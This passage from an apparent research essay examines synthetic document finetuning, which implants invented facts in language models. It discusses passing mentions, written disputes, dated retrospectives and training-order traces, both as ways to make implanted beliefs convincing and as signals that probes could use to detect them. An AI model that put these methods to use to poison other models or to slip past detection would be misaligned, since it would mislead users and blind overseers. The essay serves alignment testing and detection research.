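Both corpora taught the model to answer simple questions, but it reasoned much better with the implied facts. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut. A model trained on plain statements can learn that "Copperton" tends to appear near "Andoria" and "capital" without learning how the three are related. Models trained on the statements gave the right city nearly the same probability after "the capital city is not" as after "the capital city is". The puzzles prevent this shortcut because the wrong cities appear beside the country just as often as the right one.

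An ordinary passing mention, such as "Elena Marconi's anchoring lab", still puts the name right next to the effect, so a model can learn that the words occur together without learning the fact. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues better supports using texts that assume the fact and make the reader work it out. For example, a trading manual could list several price levels, warn of heavy orders at the ones on the Fibonacci list and leave the reader to match them up. The experiment supports even this only loosely, because it used colour puzzles, which people hardly ever write, and Zhang and colleagues say that other ways of expressing a fact remain to be explored.

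*LMEnt* (2025), which introduces tools for tracing what models learn back to their pretraining data, reports signs that the form of a mention, such as "Donald Trump" or "the 47th president", affects which facts a model learns and which it forgets. This is only a correlation, and the paper calls for experiments that replace one form with the other.

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) measured how accurate models were as questions took a claim increasingly for granted. Between the lowest and highest levels of presupposition, the accuracy of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B fell from 70.6% to 54.5% at medium reasoning effort. Qwen 3 8B, with reasoning switched on, fell only from 68.2% to 67.3%. Taking a claim for granted in a question can therefore make some models more likely to accept it, but these results don't show whether the same happens in training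 text. A direct test would train one model on texts that assert a fact and another on an equal quantity of ordinary prose that presupposes it.

### Words of surprise

Standard synthetic documents tend to present their fact as news. Slocum and colleagues counted words that express surprise and found them much more often in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web pages. This exposed the implanted facts, which finetuned models often named when the team asked whether they had any surprising or unconventional beliefs.

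Bloch points out that most saints' lives from the early Middle Ages contain nothing reliable about the saints, but are invaluable as evidence of how people lived and thought at the time of writing. The vocabulary of a synthetic corpus is likewise evidence of how the corpus was made.

The tone may also have affected the stricter probing test, in which probes picked out most implanted falsehoods. The researchers found that one of these probes relied partly on features associated with normality, and they suspect it was exploiting the documents' surprised language.

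A writer who mentions a fact in passing, such as a former tenant's employer, treats it as ordinary and has no reason to call it remarkable. Many such mentions might dilute the tone of discovery and make the question about surprising beliefs less revealing, though nobody seems to have tried this. Slocum and colleagues recommend a simpler remedy, making sure the generating model does not describe the fact as surprising. This would remove words like "remarkably", but the fact would still be in the headline.

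The fact's position is also a problem, because many SDF documents begin with it and a model trained on them alone learns to predict it everywhere. The team measured how such training changed a small model's activations on unrelated web pages. When they pushed the activations further in the same direction, the model produced text resembling its training documents. Among other remedies, they tried leaving the first third of every document out of the training signal, but settled on the masked tag and the ordinary web pages. Passing mentions would address the cause more directly, because they would appear at unpredictable points in documents about many subjects.

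### Recall without use

A model might also learn to give a fact too little importance. Researchers who use SDF in alignment tests have found that some models answer direct questions about an implanted fact correctly but ignore it in the task where it was supposed to change their behaviour. To fix this, the researchers made the fact more prominent. They dropped the masked tag and sometimes the ordinary web pages, which are meant to keep the fact from coming up too often, and wrote documents closer to the task.

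Most of these fixes conflict with passing mentions, which make the fact less prominent, but writing documents closer to the task does not. If a model is tested on writing trading software, a guide to order-routing code that mentions anchoring in one comment might help more than another profile of Dr. Marconi.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, offer a possible explanation for some of these failures. They invented countries and capitals and trained two copies of a model, mostly the small Pythia-410M, in two stages. In the first stage, one copy saw 1,000 facts only as statements, while the other saw the same facts in five forms, including questions and dialogue. In the second, both saw 1,000 new facts, all as statements.

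After training, the copy that had seen only statements and the copy that had seen five forms could both complete "The capital of X is" for more than 99% of the new facts they were tested on. When the prompt was a list item, "- Capital of X:", the statement-only copy was never right, while the five-form copy was right 97.7% of the time. Training the statement-only copy four times as long in the second stage did not help. Success depended mainly on the few words just before the answer.

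Even when the early practice paired countries with the wrong capitals, the model retrieved 68% of the new facts, averaged over the list prompt and one other unfamiliar form. Practice on currencies raised this to 94%, while practice on statements alone gave about 1%. A model can therefore have learned a fact and still fail to retrieve it when the prompt takes an unfamiliar form.

This is a reason to put facts in varied contexts, but passing mentions may not vary enough in form. With only 5% exposure to the other forms, the model answered 38% of the list prompts, compared with 0.3% after the same exposure to reworded statements. Thousands of passing mentions in similar prose might help as little as the reworded statements did. Large chat models have also been trained on far more questions and lists than Pythia-410M, so their failures to use a fact may have other causes.

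### The price of small mentions

A passing mention contains only a few words about the fact, so a corpus designer needs many documents. Slocum and colleagues saw belief appear between one and five million training tokens. As an illustration, suppose a model needs 2.5 million tokens about the fact. If each document is 500 tokens long and entirely about the fact, 5,000 documents are enough. If each document has only one 20-token mention, the designer needs 125,000.

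A corpus can also combine passing mentions with standard documents. If passing mentions supply a tenth of the tokens about the fact, or 250,000, they require 12,500 documents, and 4,500 standard documents supply the rest. The costs below assume about $4 per million tokens, the price that Slocum and colleagues mostly paid.

| Corpus | Documents | Total tokens | Cost of writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard documents only | 5,000 | 2.5 million | $10 |
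| A tenth of the fact's tokens in passing mentions | 17,000 | 8.5 million | $34 |
| Passing mentions only | 125,000 | 62.5 million | $250 |

About 74% of the documents in the combined corpus mention the fact only in passing. This corpus costs $24 more than the standard one, so money is not much of an obstacle, although training takes longer in proportion to the number of tokens. It may be harder to get a language model to write 12,500 documents on different subjects without reusing the same few names and situations.

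Shorter documents would reduce the cost. At 110 words, the shortest length in Sutradhar and Roger's pipeline, a document has roughly 150 tokens. The corpus of passing mentions alone would then have about 19 million tokens and cost $75.

A designer could also add mentions to existing text. The standard training mix contains 40,000 ordinary web pages, and one mention in each would supply 800,000 tokens about the fact without any new documents. But mentioning the fact on every page would defeat the purpose of including those pages. Mentioning it on one page in a hundred would be safer, but would supply only 8,000 tokens.

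All these figures assume that a token about the fact has the same effect wherever it appears. The 125,000 documents could be far more than needed if a model learns more from implied facts, as happened in the colour puzzles, but might be too few if belief depends on direct reinforcement.

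## Adding disagreement about details

Passing mentions add variety to how documents bring up a fact, but the documents still agree with one another. If Dr. Marconi's effect were real, people would have argued over how large it is, who noticed it first and whether anyone can make money from it, but a standard synthetic corpus contains no such arguments.

Dissent is disagreement between documents about a fact, usually about its details. Documents can also correct earlier reports or deny the fact outright. These invented examples show how much of the claim each kind leaves unchallenged.

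| Kind | Example | Core claim |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute over size | Aurelius Capital reports forecasts 23% more accurate. We could reproduce only 9%. | Intact |
| Dispute over credit | Marconi gets the citations, but a group in Turin presented the same result two years earlier. | Intact |
| Correction | An earlier version of this article gave the Oxford sample as 41 million trades. It was 14 million. | Intact |
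| Dispute over cause | Orders do bunch at 61.8%, but only because charting software draws a line there. | Partly denied |
| Denial | I ran Marconi's test on five years of order data. There is no effect. | Denied |

You can sort a new example by assuming the objector is right and checking whether the implanted fact is still true. If the true gain is 9%, traders still drift towards Fibonacci levels. If the Turin group got there first, the effect was only discovered earlier than people thought. But if traders are deliberately following a line on their screens, the claim that they drift unconsciously is false, even though the bunching is real. A newspaper correction might fix a misprint, which leaves the fact intact, or retract the whole story.

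How much disagreement is realistic depends on the fact. Economists would probably dispute a striking claim about traders' unconscious habits, and some would report finding no such effect, but hardly anyone would argue about the month Indonesia withdrew an application.

### Why perfect agreement looks suspicious

Suppose 100 people write about the Oxford study independently, and each has a 95% chance of giving the number of trades correctly. The chance that all 100 get it right is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. On average, five would get it wrong.

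If all 100 accounts had copied the number from one press release, they would agree almost every time. The same is true if a language model wrote them all from one universe context. Perfect agreement is therefore about 170 times as likely with copying as without it. A reader who gave copying a 1% chance before seeing perfect agreement should now give it about 63%.

This works only for details that people often get wrong. If 100 independent writers each have a 99.9% chance of getting a detail right, they will all get it right about 90% of the time, so it isn't suspicious when every account spells "Oxford" correctly. In a very large corpus, though, complete agreement is suspicious even on easy details. If 40,000 documents mention a detail and each writer has a 99.99% chance of getting it right, they will all get it right only about 2% of the time.

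The copied number may still be correct if the press release was accurate, but the reader doesn't have the assurance of 100 separate checks.

Lawyers and historians made the same argument long before anyone quantified it. Paley prized undesigned agreements, but he also observed in his *Evidences of Christianity* that honest witnesses usually agree on the substance of an event and differ over its circumstances, and that very close agreement makes a court suspect collusion. In science, Gregor Mendel's plant-breeding results match his predictions so closely that people have questioned them since the early twentieth century.

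### When more witnesses make a weaker case

In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) worked out how unanimous evidence can lower confidence in what it supports. Their main example is an identity parade, in which witnesses try to pick out a criminal from a line of people. Using error rates from an earlier experiment, they assume that a witness picks the suspect 52% of the time if the suspect is guilty and about 13% of the time if innocent.

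They then add a hidden failure. In 1% of cases something biases the parade, for example because the suspect is the only person who fits the description. Witnesses at a biased parade pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If half of all suspects are guilty, the probability of guilt after n witnesses have all picked the suspect is:

(0.99 × 0.52^n + 0.01 × 0.9^n) ÷ (0.99 × (0.52^n + 0.133^n) + 0.02 × 0.9^n)

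The probability is 79% after one witness, peaks at 94% after three unanimous witnesses, and falls to 59% after ten, because ten identifications in a row are so unlikely at a fair parade that bias becomes the better explanation. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks at five witnesses and is lower after ten than after three.

The same assumptions can show what a little disagreement is worth. Suppose there are ten witnesses and not all of them pick the suspect.

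| Witnesses who pick the suspect | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 59% |
| 9 of 10 | 82% |
| 8 of 10 | 97% |

Two witnesses who fail to pick the suspect make the case much stronger, since witnesses at a biased parade rarely fail.

Another example concerns a Roman pot and a laboratory test for whether it was made in Britain or Italy. Some potters used a process that makes the test give a British result almost regardless of where the pot was made. After enough British results in a row, confidence that the pot is British settles at the share of these contaminated pots that really are British, whether that is 50% or 80%. Similarly, someone who reads thousands of unanimous documents about Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring should end up asking how often a claim is true when somebody has arranged for every document to support it.

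Gunn and colleagues connect their result to a rule of ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, a court that used 23 judges for most capital cases, needed at least 13 votes to condemn a defendant, but acquitted the defendant if all 23 voted to condemn. Gunn and colleagues use estimated error rates for modern juries to calculate that guilt becomes less likely as the vote nears unanimity. They acknowledge that judges who deliberate together are not independent. The Talmud gives a different reason for the rule, that sentencing had to wait a day in case new points emerged for the defence.

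The identity parade is an imperfect model for a corpus because a witness who doesn't pick the suspect fails to support the main claim, while a writer who puts the gain at 9% still supports it. Disagreement over details helps less directly, by making it less likely that someone coordinated the accounts.

### Where discrepancies come from

Discrepancies point to independence only if independent writers produce them more often than fabricators do, and careless fabricators produce many. For example, a bug caused contradictions in Wang and colleagues' first drafts. If a sloppy generator and independent journalists both get the number of trades wrong in five articles out of 100, those errors don't help a reader tell the two apart.

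A corpus designer can also add errors deliberately, by instructing the generating model to misstate the sample size in one document out of 20. This is like coaching some witnesses at an identity parade to hesitate. The table above depends on biased parades producing few failures, so if organisers can produce failures at the natural rate, the failures no longer distinguish fair parades from biased ones. Discrepancies therefore don't show that a corpus is genuine, although their absence can still expose a careless designer.

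Realistic errors are harder to produce than random ones because mistakes in real reporting tend to spread. For example, a news agency might print 41 million instead of 14 million, and a dozen outlets copy it. The agency issues a correction, but some outlets never update their pages, and a blogger still has the wrong figure three years later. A generator that changes the number at random would produce 13.2 million in one document and 15.1 million in the next, which looks more like noise than copying. A designer could script the whole history of a mistake, but would have to plan it across documents and dates.

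### Writing disputes into a corpus

Current pipelines tend to remove disagreement. Sutradhar and Roger start from a universe context that treats the fact as uncontroversially true, and none of their four stances involves disagreement. Their editing pass removes any allusion to the true version of the fact, so it would also delete most denials and many corrections, since a correction usually mentions what it replaces.

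One of their models, given a false fact in its prompt, dismissed the true account as outdated, which supplied some of the missing history. A real change of scientific opinion would leave many documents by people who still held the old view, but this editing pass would remove such documents.

The designers have a good reason for this, because consistency with the universe context strengthens belief. One compromise would be to keep the core of the fact fixed and leave a few details open. The universe context would list perhaps five open questions, the positions people take on each, and who holds them. In the running example, Dr. Chen might always argue that the effect is small and Dr. Marconi that it is large. Some document ideas would come with a position, but most would not. The revision step would check the core of the fact against the universe context and the writer's opinions against the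 list of positions.

Adding disagreement doesn't require extra documents. If a tenth of a 40,000-document corpus mentioned a dispute, the designer would have to keep each person's opinions consistent across 4,000 documents, and most of the added work would be checking that they are.

Written disputes might also make a belief more robust. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained already drew on the universe context when challenged. If the corpus included a critic who blamed charting software and a reply from Dr. Marconi, the model would have an answer to that objection. The reply would have to be good, because training would also teach the model the objection.

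### Learning from conflicting details

The best evidence that a model can learn a claim separately from its details comes from misinformation about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police in New South Wales had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over fires they allegedly lit on purpose, but Facebook users claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a Qwen3.5 model on these posts and asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Fifteen of its 36 answers presented arson arrests as fact, but only seven of those gave the number as 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13.

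They then wrote passages that varied the number and the wording separately. After training on passages about arrests for arson, the model asserted arrests in 7 of 12 answers when the number was 24, and in 8 of 12 when it was 183. After training on passages about charges, it never asserted arrests, whichever number the passages gave. The model therefore learned the story and the number separately. Within each version, however, every passage gave the same number, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when documents disagree. It also covers only one claim and few answers.

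A related result suggests that models can retain a rough impression of a figure after losing its exact value. As training on the original posts continued, the models nearly stopped reporting 183, but the figures they gave were still usually far too high. If every disputed estimate of Aurelius Capital's gain is positive, a model may likewise retain the claim that the forecasts improved but lose the size of the improvement. This evidence is limited because models trained on unrelated text also drifted towards high numbers, though less often.

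Which figure the model learns probably depends on how often each one appears. *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023) counted how often pairs of words appeared in the same training document. Asked where Tim Mitchell was born, the model GPT-J 6B answered London instead of the correct answer, Detroit. London appeared with his name 246 times and Detroit 19 times. In 38% of its errors, the model preferred a word that appeared with the subject more often than the correct answer did.

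The source of a claim can also affect which version a model favours. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people, with five biographies for each version. When one version was written like a newspaper and the other like a novel, the model favoured the newspaper-style version 64% of the time. In another experiment, they attributed the two versions to different invented newspapers. If other biographies mostly backed one newspaper, the model also favoured that newspaper's version for people about whom neither newspaper had any backing. If other biographies backed both newspapers equally, the model had almost no preference.

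A designer who wants a model to favor the standard account could therefore put it in trade magazines and leave most of the dissent to forum posts. But the preference for formal writing is modest, and the documents would lack the arguments between experts that a real finding attracts.

It may also matter whether dissenters agree with each other. Krestnikov (2026, *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*) trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an error. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would assign 50% probability to the correct solution and 50% to all possible errors combined. A model with 86 million parameters assigned the correct solution 59% when the errors were random, but 49% when they all followed one false rule. Smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution in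 either case, and the correct solution was still favoured over a false rule of another kind.

These results transfer only loosely, because a model can work out the answer to a maths problem but not how many trades an institute analysed. There is still a simple numerical reason to spread disagreement over many figures. Suppose 70% of the documents that mention Aurelius Capital's gain put it at 23%. If the other 30% are split evenly among ten figures, each of those figures appears in only 3% of the documents. If they all give 9% instead, that figure appears in 30% of the documents, and the model could plausibly learn it.

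In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) studied what such a rival does inside a model. They trained four models on invented biographies, including 1,000 pairs that differed only in the person's university or employer. For comparison, they also trained the same models on only one biography from each pair. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, confidence in an answer rose steadily in both versions until about layer 40. After that, it rose almost to certainty in the version trained without conflicts and fell in the other. The researchers suggest that separate circuits may store the competing answers.

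A designer might want some of this uncertainty. Models are also less certain about disputed real facts than about settled ones, according to earlier work that Pham and colleagues cite, so a corpus with no dissent might leave a model unnaturally sure of every detail. But *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) warns that the uncertainty can make answers unstable. A model can be unsure of a figure without knowing that experts disagree about it. To answer that estimates range from 9% to 23%, it probably needs some documents that describe the dispute, such as a review article that cites both figures.

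### Learning from denials

Denials are riskier, because a model that learned to treat them as true would stop treating the fact as true. Some evidence suggests that models learn poorly from denials. The counts that predicted GPT-J's errors didn't depend on what each document said about a pair of words, so a document rejecting a connection counted the same as one asserting it. For example, a forum post insisting that Elena Marconi discovered nothing about Fibonacci levels still puts her name beside the effect. Zhang and colleagues also found that models trained on plain statements hardly distinguished "is" from "is not".

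Neither study trained models on denials, so this is only an inference. More directly, Slocum and colleagues found that documents labelled as false still increased belief, though less than unlabelled ones. In the bushfire study, however, models trained on corrected versions of the posts asserted arson arrests in only 3 of 36 answers, close to the 1 of 36 after training on unrelated text. But a writer can correct a post without repeating its claim, so this result may be weak evidence about texts that repeat a claim to reject it.

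False training can also keep affecting a model after it is retrained on the truth. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capital cities, then trained them on the true ones. The models went back to preferring the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons. The researchers also tested them with a guessing game, in which a fixed rule used a model's answers to yes-or-no questions to choose one of eight cities. The rule chose the right capital only 10.8% of the time for these models, which is worse than chance, compared with 88.4% for models that had received the same correction without the false training.

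When the models chose wrongly, they usually chose something other than the false capital, so they had not kept the false belief. They seem to have lost the ability to use what they knew. The later correction did much less harm when the first round of training had included the true statements alongside the false ones.

If models absorb a claim even from text that denies it, denials reduce belief only a little, but they also do little to teach a model that people contest the claim. The evidence supports a weaker version of this premise, that labels marking a claim as false reduce belief without removing it. Nobody has established how a model represents a claim that some of its documents assert and others reject. A designer therefore has better reason to add disputes about how large the effect is and who deserves credit for it, in which even the critics assume the effect is real, than to add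 writers who say it doesn't exist. But for a finding as surprising as Dr. Marconi's, sceptics would be among the first to write about it, and this approach would leave them out.

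## Dating some texts as later references

People argue about a discovery while it is new. Years later they usually cite it without defending it, teach it to students or tell how it came about. A retrospective is a text, dated well after the discovery, that looks back on it or treats it as settled. Retrospectives can take several forms, shown here with invented examples.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
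| Anniversary piece | Five years ago this week, a paper about retail traders made Elena Marconi briefly famous. |
| Later citation | Following Marconi's 2018 paper, we exclude orders placed near Fibonacci levels. |
| Revised textbook | This edition adds a section on unconscious anchoring to chapter 9. |
| Obituary | He backed Aurelius Capital when few investors took anchoring seriously. |
| "How we got here" history | Before 2018, most brokers assumed that customers chose these prices on purpose. |

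The obituary is also a passing mention, since its subject is the investor. But a passing mention can have any date, unlike a retrospective, which depends on years having passed since the events it describes.

### Why later references count as evidence

A news story from 2018 is evidence that somebody announced a discovery, but not that the result held up. Suppose a reader is 50% confident in a finding. If journalists cover sound and unsound findings equally, one more news story leaves that confidence unchanged. If textbook authors include 10% of the findings that hold up and 1% of those that don't within six years, a textbook entry raises it to 91%.

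A later citation can show that people relied on the finding. A trading desk that planned its orders around the 61.8% level for five years would probably have noticed if prices did nothing unusual there.

This reasoning assumes that textbook authors and traders made their own choices, but a corpus designer can generate a textbook entry as easily as a news story.

Retrospectives can make up much of what people write about older events. *From UNDRR Reports to Event Records* (2026) describes a collection of documents about disaster risk. Only 67 of the documents are known to have been published before 2000, though more than a third have no known publication year. The collection has 778 dated records of disasters from before 2000, which is 22.3% of all its dated records. Later reports revisit old disasters as case studies and background. The share may be lower in other fields, since disaster planners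 have a special reason to study the past.

### A farewell to the Great Red Spot

The farewell to Jupiter's Great Red Spot in Sutradhar and Roger's training data shows that a pipeline can produce a retrospective without being designed to. The writer dates the storm's loss to 11 December 2026 but says textbooks have already switched to the past tense.

Publishers usually need a year or more to revise a textbook, so the writer should be looking back from about 2028. But the opening reads like a reaction to fresh news, and the printed lines give no date of writing. The pipeline has no setting for that date, so a designer who wants a known proportion of retrospectives would have to add one.

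### A dated corpus for the running example

The corpus below follows Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring from its discovery to a textbook. All the dates after 2018 are invented for this illustration.

| Year | Document | What the writer could know |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | News story about Dr. Marconi's paper | One researcher claims to have found the effect |
| 2019 | Magazine feature on the Oxford analysis | Orders cluster in a sample of 14 million trades |
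| 2020 | Conference report on Dr. Chen's brain scans | There is a proposed mechanism |
| 2021 | Interview with a new engineer at Aurelius Capital | The fund has rebuilt its forecasts |
| 2022 | Trade magazine profile of the fund | The fund reports a 23% gain in accuracy |
| 2023 | Anniversary piece | All of the above, and which disputes lasted |
| 2024 | Textbook entry | The effect merits two sentences and a citation |

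To check the corpus, a designer can give every detail an earliest possible date and reject any document that mentions the detail before then. For example, the designer would reject a 2018 news story that quotes the fund's 23% gain.

The standard pipeline makes such mistakes likely because the universe context describes the finished story, and the model is given all of it for every document. A simple remedy is to give the model only what people knew by the document's date. Checking against a list of details would still miss some anachronisms. For example, a reporter in 2018 could not call the paper "the first of Marconi's three studies of anchoring", even if every fact in that phrase later came true.

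Not every document needs to state its year. In *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026), fewer than 2.5% of the Wikipedia articles taken from dated snapshots contain the year of their snapshot. News stories state dates more often, but in much other writing a reader has to infer the date from what the writer knows.

Checking a complicated story can take a lot of work. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, had language models invent elections, disasters and sports tournaments for the years 2030 to 2035. The result contains 24,530 entities, including people, places and events. The researchers checked that each entity made sense alone, for example that a typhoon's wind speed matched its severity. They also checked that no two disasters struck the same place at once, and they edited about 35%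 of the entities by hand. When they generated news articles about these events, they extracted the factual statements from each article and rewrote any text that conflicted with the rest.

A few dating mistakes may not matter, because real collections have misdated texts too. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) gives the example of scanned print with the wrong date, which can leak later knowledge into a supposedly older collection. But if every early document in a corpus anticipates the same later result, a clerical error is an unlikely explanation.

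### Writing in the style of an earlier year

A document's style can also reveal its date. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models write like English-language authors between 1831 and 1930. When GPT-6 was asked for something from 1884, a classifier usually dated the result to within four years. But GPT-6 scored only 24 out of 100 on a second classifier, which was trained to tell authentic historical text from machine imitations. When shown one of their own weak answers beside an authentic one, reasoning models picked the authentic answer 71% to 84% of the time.

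*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that fine-tuning on period prose produced text that fooled an automated judge but not human readers.

Prose from 2018 is easier to imitate than prose from 1884, because ordinary prose has changed so little since 2018. The greater risk is that the text sounds like a language model. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) estimates how likely the documents in three large pretraining collections are to be machine-written, and the estimate rises sharply in recent years. An article with a chatbot's mannerisms would therefore stand out more if dated 2018 than if dated 2024, so designers have the most reason to take care with the earliest reports.

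### The real texts that should mention it

Even an internally consistent corpus has to fit with everything else people wrote in those years. *Dated Data* (2024) divides sources of training data into three kinds: those that people keep updating, such as Wikipedia; those that grow by adding new items, such as newspapers; and those that never change, such as books. A real discovery from 2018 would affect each kind differently.

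Wikipedia's editors would have revised its article on Fibonacci trading levels, so a snapshot from 2023 should mention Dr. Marconi. Newspapers would have published new stories about her and left their old ones unchanged. A finance textbook from 2015 would rightly omit her, but some printed after 2020 should include her. The Oxford institute's annual reports and rankings of Swiss hedge funds should also refer to her.

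A lack of later references is more suspicious in a country whose events are well covered. *TiEBe* (2025) uses Wikipedia pages that list each country's notable events by year, and finds that the United States and the United Kingdom have many times more listed events than the average country, while most African countries have very few. Research at Oxford and Stanford would therefore be in the two best-covered countries, though a minor result in behavioural finance might still not qualify for such a page.

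Retrospectives can make this problem worse. A lone news story from 2018 is compatible with a discovery that everybody forgot, but a textbook entry from 2024 implies six years of papers, lectures and arguments, so a reader should expect to find more traces in organic text. Modest retrospectives are safer in this respect. For example, a former colleague's memoir could recall the week when reporters kept phoning Dr. Marconi, without implying that interest continued afterwards.

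### Three clocks

A document's date, the model's knowledge cutoff and the point in training when the model sees the document are separate. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the knowledge of Llama 3.3, the model Slocum and colleagues mostly used, ends around October 2023. For that model, the three times would be as follows.

| Document | Date in the text | Relation to the cutoff | When the model sees it |
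|---|---|---|---|
| Real news story about another discovery | 2018 | Before | At some point in pretraining |
| Synthetic news story about Dr. Marconi | 2018 | Before | After pretraining |
| Synthetic textbook entry | 2024 | After | After pretraining |

A designer can freely choose the date in the text. The cutoff determines which organic texts the model could have read, so real textbooks from 2024 give a model no evidence against the effect if it never saw them. Changing the date in the text does not affect the third clock.

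### Facts from before and after the cutoff

If a fact dates from well before the training cutoff, earlier texts should already mention it. Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring, for example, should have left about five years of traces in Llama 3.3's training data, and synthetic retrospectives can only imitate them. A false fact that contradicts a well-known one is even harder to implant. Zheng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on altered facts, such as the United Kingdom belonging to Oceania. The true version of each fact links two things that appear together in at least 1,000 Wikipedia articles. After training, the model answered only 18% of questions about related facts correctly.

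An implanted event dated to the last year or two before a model's cutoff may need fewer later references, because some models know much less about that period. Pęzik and colleagues asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and scored each answer from 0 to 2. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. It declined to answer 29% of questions about the first period and 47% about the second, so caution may explain some of the drop. Grok 4 stayed near 1.7 until late 2024, so not every model knows much less about recent events.

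A designer also cannot find the cutoff by asking the model. Grok 4 gave a date a year too early, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, although its scores held steady until September 2023.

Recent years can be mentioned less often in training data partly because most later references to them have not yet been written. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) counted phrases such as "In 2010" in the pretraining data of OLMo 2, an open model whose data runs to 2023. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second. By 2023, people had been writing about those years for over a decade but had barely begun to write about 2022 in retrospect.

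A fact dated after the model's training cutoff needs almost no invented history, because the model has no organic text from that time. But the model may respond as if it could not know such a fact. When asked openly about events after its cutoff, the finetuned model in Slocum and colleagues' study refused about 20% of the time because the event was too recent, compared with 50% for the original model. After-cutoff facts were also the weakest category when Sutradhar and Roger supplied facts in the prompt. Their model had no other knowledge of the events and tended to attribute the facts to the prompt.

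Retrospectives on such facts must also be dated further in the future. For example, if a writer in 2030 looks back on Jupiter's lost storm, the designer must either invent the events of the intervening four years or avoid mentioning them.

The model may not treat the event as past, either. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and checked whether the next word was past tense, like "was", or present or future, like "is" or "will". Across 13 models, the year at which the past tense stopped being more likely was on average within about ten months of the cutoff. Models seem to learn where the present falls from how often each year appears with each tense in pretraining.

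The researchers then trained versions of a small OLMo 2 model on chat data in which they had shifted every mentioned year by a fixed amount. When asked for the current year, the models gave the shifted year almost exactly. But the year at which their verb tense switched matched the target in only one of eight cases. This suggests that documents looking back on 2026 could teach a model what happened that year without teaching it that the year is over. That is only an inference, because the experiment used chat data rather than synthetic documents.

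### Many dates, one place in training

The third clock matters if a model keeps some record of when it learned things. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, tested this with questions and answers about when 16,000 famous people were born, what they did and similar facts. They replaced each name with a random string so that the model could not draw on what it already knew. Then they split the people into six groups and finetuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small open-weight model, on one group after another.

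Afterwards they asked the model about each made-up name, using a question format absent from training, and recorded its activations. They averaged the activations for each group and projected the six averages onto a plane. The averages lay roughly on a straight line, in exactly the order of training. In this sense, the activations encode training order along a single direction. Four separate runs with different names gave nearly parallel lines.

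Probes could tell the first group from the last with over 90% accuracy, even for people left out of the probes' training. Guessing would give 50%. Neighbouring groups were harder to separate. The signal faded slowly. After 30 more passes through all six groups shuffled together, the probes were still right about 63% of the time.

The direction only roughly indicates when the model was trained on a group. Training on an early group again moved that group to the recent end of the line, and training on any group for longer also moved it toward that end. Differences in activation size or in the model's confidence did not fully explain the result.

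An SDF corpus resembles one of these groups. Its documents may carry dates from 2018 to 2024, but Elena Marconi and Aurelius Capital first appear in the model's training during the same late stage, and then appear thousands of times. Their names could therefore fall together at the recent end of the line, while names from real discoveries of 2018 would not. Mixing in ordinary web pages doesn't obviously help, because those pages never mention Marconi.

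When the researchers shuffled all six groups together from the start as a control, the probes did no better than chance. Scattering the synthetic documents through pretraining should therefore hide them much better, but few designers can rerun pretraining to implant a fact.

These experiments used artificial data and models of up to 8 billion parameters. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise the possibility that a model could use the signal to spot facts implanted by SDF, but they did not test this.

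Other work has found traces of training order in trained models. *Pythia* (2023) reported that order had little effect on which passages models memorised word for word. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, used a more sensitive measure, the probability that a model gives to each training text. Texts from later in pretraining tended to get higher probabilities, even though the developers had shuffled the data. The pattern was still detectable after further finetuning in most of over 40 models. However, the pattern is too noisy to date a single document, and the test requires a record of the original training order, which the model does not have.

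### Can training order reveal a falsehood?

The order in which a model learns facts is not by itself evidence of whether they are true. A developer might end training with a newly licensed archive of trade magazines, so the model would learn many true facts from 2018 very late. Order can still affect which facts a model recalls, whether or not they are true. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, models that had learned facts one after another from repeated statements sometimes could no longer use an earlier one. In those cases, about 69% of their answers gave the newest fact instead.

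A mismatch between two of the clocks is more informative. If people had discussed a discovery since 2018, texts about it should appear throughout pretraining. If they all appear at the end, somebody may have added them on purpose, though the trade magazine archive would produce the same mismatch.

Even with a good probe, it would be hard to find one implanted fact among everything a model has learned. Suppose one name in 1,000 first appeared in the last stage of training, and a probe classifies both early and late names correctly 90% of the time. If the probe marks Elena Marconi as late, the chance that this label is correct is under 1%, because the probe also marks about 100 of the other 999 names as late.

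Several names from one story provide much stronger evidence than one. If the probe also classifies Aurelius Capital and the name of the effect as late, and its errors are independent, the chance that the story arrived late rises to about 42%. Errors on names from the same documents are probably not independent, so the true figure would be lower. Still, each invented name in a universe context adds another chance of detecting the batch with a probe.

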